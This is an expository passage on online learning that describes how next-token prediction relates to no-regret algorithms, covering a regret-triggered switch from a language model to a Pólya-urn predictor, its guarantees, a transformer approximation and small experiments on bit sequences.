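Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, and under some conditions this alone can produce a no-regret rule. Park and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for GPT-4's successes. They suppose that the training text contains noisy reports of losses, followed by a good action for the true, hidden loss. Under further assumptions about the noise, a model that predicts the action from the reports behaves like *follow-the-perturbed-leader*, a known no-regret algorithm that adds random noise to each action's total loss and chooses the action with the lowest result. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4's training data fit these assumptions.

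In *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026) ask when a predictor can be made safe against an adversary without changing its ordinary predictions much. The tokens are the opponent's moves or other states of the environment. The player knows the payoff of every action in every state and uses the model to predict the next state.

If the predictions are correct, always choosing the action with the highest expected payoff gives an expected regret of at most zero. However, an adversary can defeat this deterministic rule as easily as it can defeat follow-the-leader, by always choosing the state that the player did not bet on. Mohri and colleagues therefore choose actions with a softmax over expected payoffs, at a temperature of 1/√T.

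A model that randomises can still have high regret if its predictions ignore the past. For example, a model that always gives the next bit a one-in-three chance of being 1 has high regret on a sequence of all ones. A *Pólya urn* model avoids this by giving each token a probability proportional to one plus the number of times it has appeared. The softmax response to this model closely resembles the Hedge algorithm and is no-regret.

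The construction combines the original predictor with the urn:

1. After each round s, compute the average regret per round that the original model's predictions would have produced so far, and the corresponding figure for the urn.
2. Keep using the original model while its figure is no more than a set margin above the urn's.
3. Once it exceeds the margin, use the urn for the rest of the game.

With |A| actions, the margin is (log |A|)/√T + √(8(1 + α)(log T)/s), where a larger α makes false alarms rarer. If the data come from the distribution that the model learned, its regret exceeds the margin with probability at most |A|T^(−α). The probabilities that the old and new models give to any set of sequences also differ by at most |A|T^(−α). If an adversary chooses the data, the switch limits regret enough that regret per round still goes to zero as T grows. The SMART algorithm described earlier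 also relies on a single switch.

For 1,024 binary tokens and α = 1, the distribution changes by at most 0.2%. But the margin is loose, because at the end of the game it still allows an excess regret of 0.35 per round, and a correct guess is worth only 1.

A similar safeguard could run as ordinary code around any language model, without further training. With two actions, 100 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, a program could use the model's choices until their regret exceeds 6, then switch to a fresh copy of FTRL. Regret at the switch is at most 7, and FTRL adds at most 5.9, so the total cannot exceed 12.9 on any loss sequence. The program requires the losses of both actions, so it cannot be used for bandit problems.

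### Limited context and training

The construction can fail if the model's input is limited to the last L tokens, because checking an old prediction requires the L tokens before it, and some of these have already left the window. Mohri and colleagues construct two processes that look equally random within such a window but always continue in opposite ways, so a model that follows one closely must do badly on the other. With L = T/2, they prove that for one such model, every replacement with the same window either changes the distribution by more than 1/24 or has a worst-case regret above 1/24 per round. A longer window of L′ tokens solves the problem, with regret per round of order 1/√(L′ − L), up to logarithmic factors.

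They also show that a transformer can approximate the switching rule with four extra layers. Learning the rule from ordinary samples would be difficult, because the situations that trigger a switch almost never occur in them. Mohri and colleagues therefore build a special training set:

1. Sample sequences from the original distribution.
2. Sample an equal number from the urn, and keep only those on which the original model's regret per round exceeds 1.5/√t at some round t.
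3. In the kept urn sequences, leave every token up to that point out of the training loss. This is the masking step. The network learns how to continue after high regret without learning to produce the history that led to it.

They tested this on a three-layer transformer and sequences of 1,024 bits. In the original distribution, each bit is 1 with probability 1/3 in the first half and 2/3 in the second. On this distribution, the new network kept the original's regret of about −0.16 per round, close to the −1/6 that perfect knowledge of the distribution would give. On seven other distributions, including some in which the probability of a 1 rose and fell periodically, its regret approached zero.

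The trained network's next-token predictions differed from the original network's by 2% to 3% on average. Two copies of the original trained from different random starting points differed by 1.6%, and a network trained only on the urn differed from the original by 15% to 17%. Small differences accumulate over 1,024 tokens, so the distance between whole-sequence distributions was about 0.7 to 0.76, compared with 0.42 between the two copies. The trained network therefore did not achieve the negligible change that the theorem guarantees for the exact construction.

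The worst-case guarantee also applies only to the exact construction. All eight test distributions drew their bits independently of the network's predictions, so the experiment did not test the network against an adversary that reacts to its choices.
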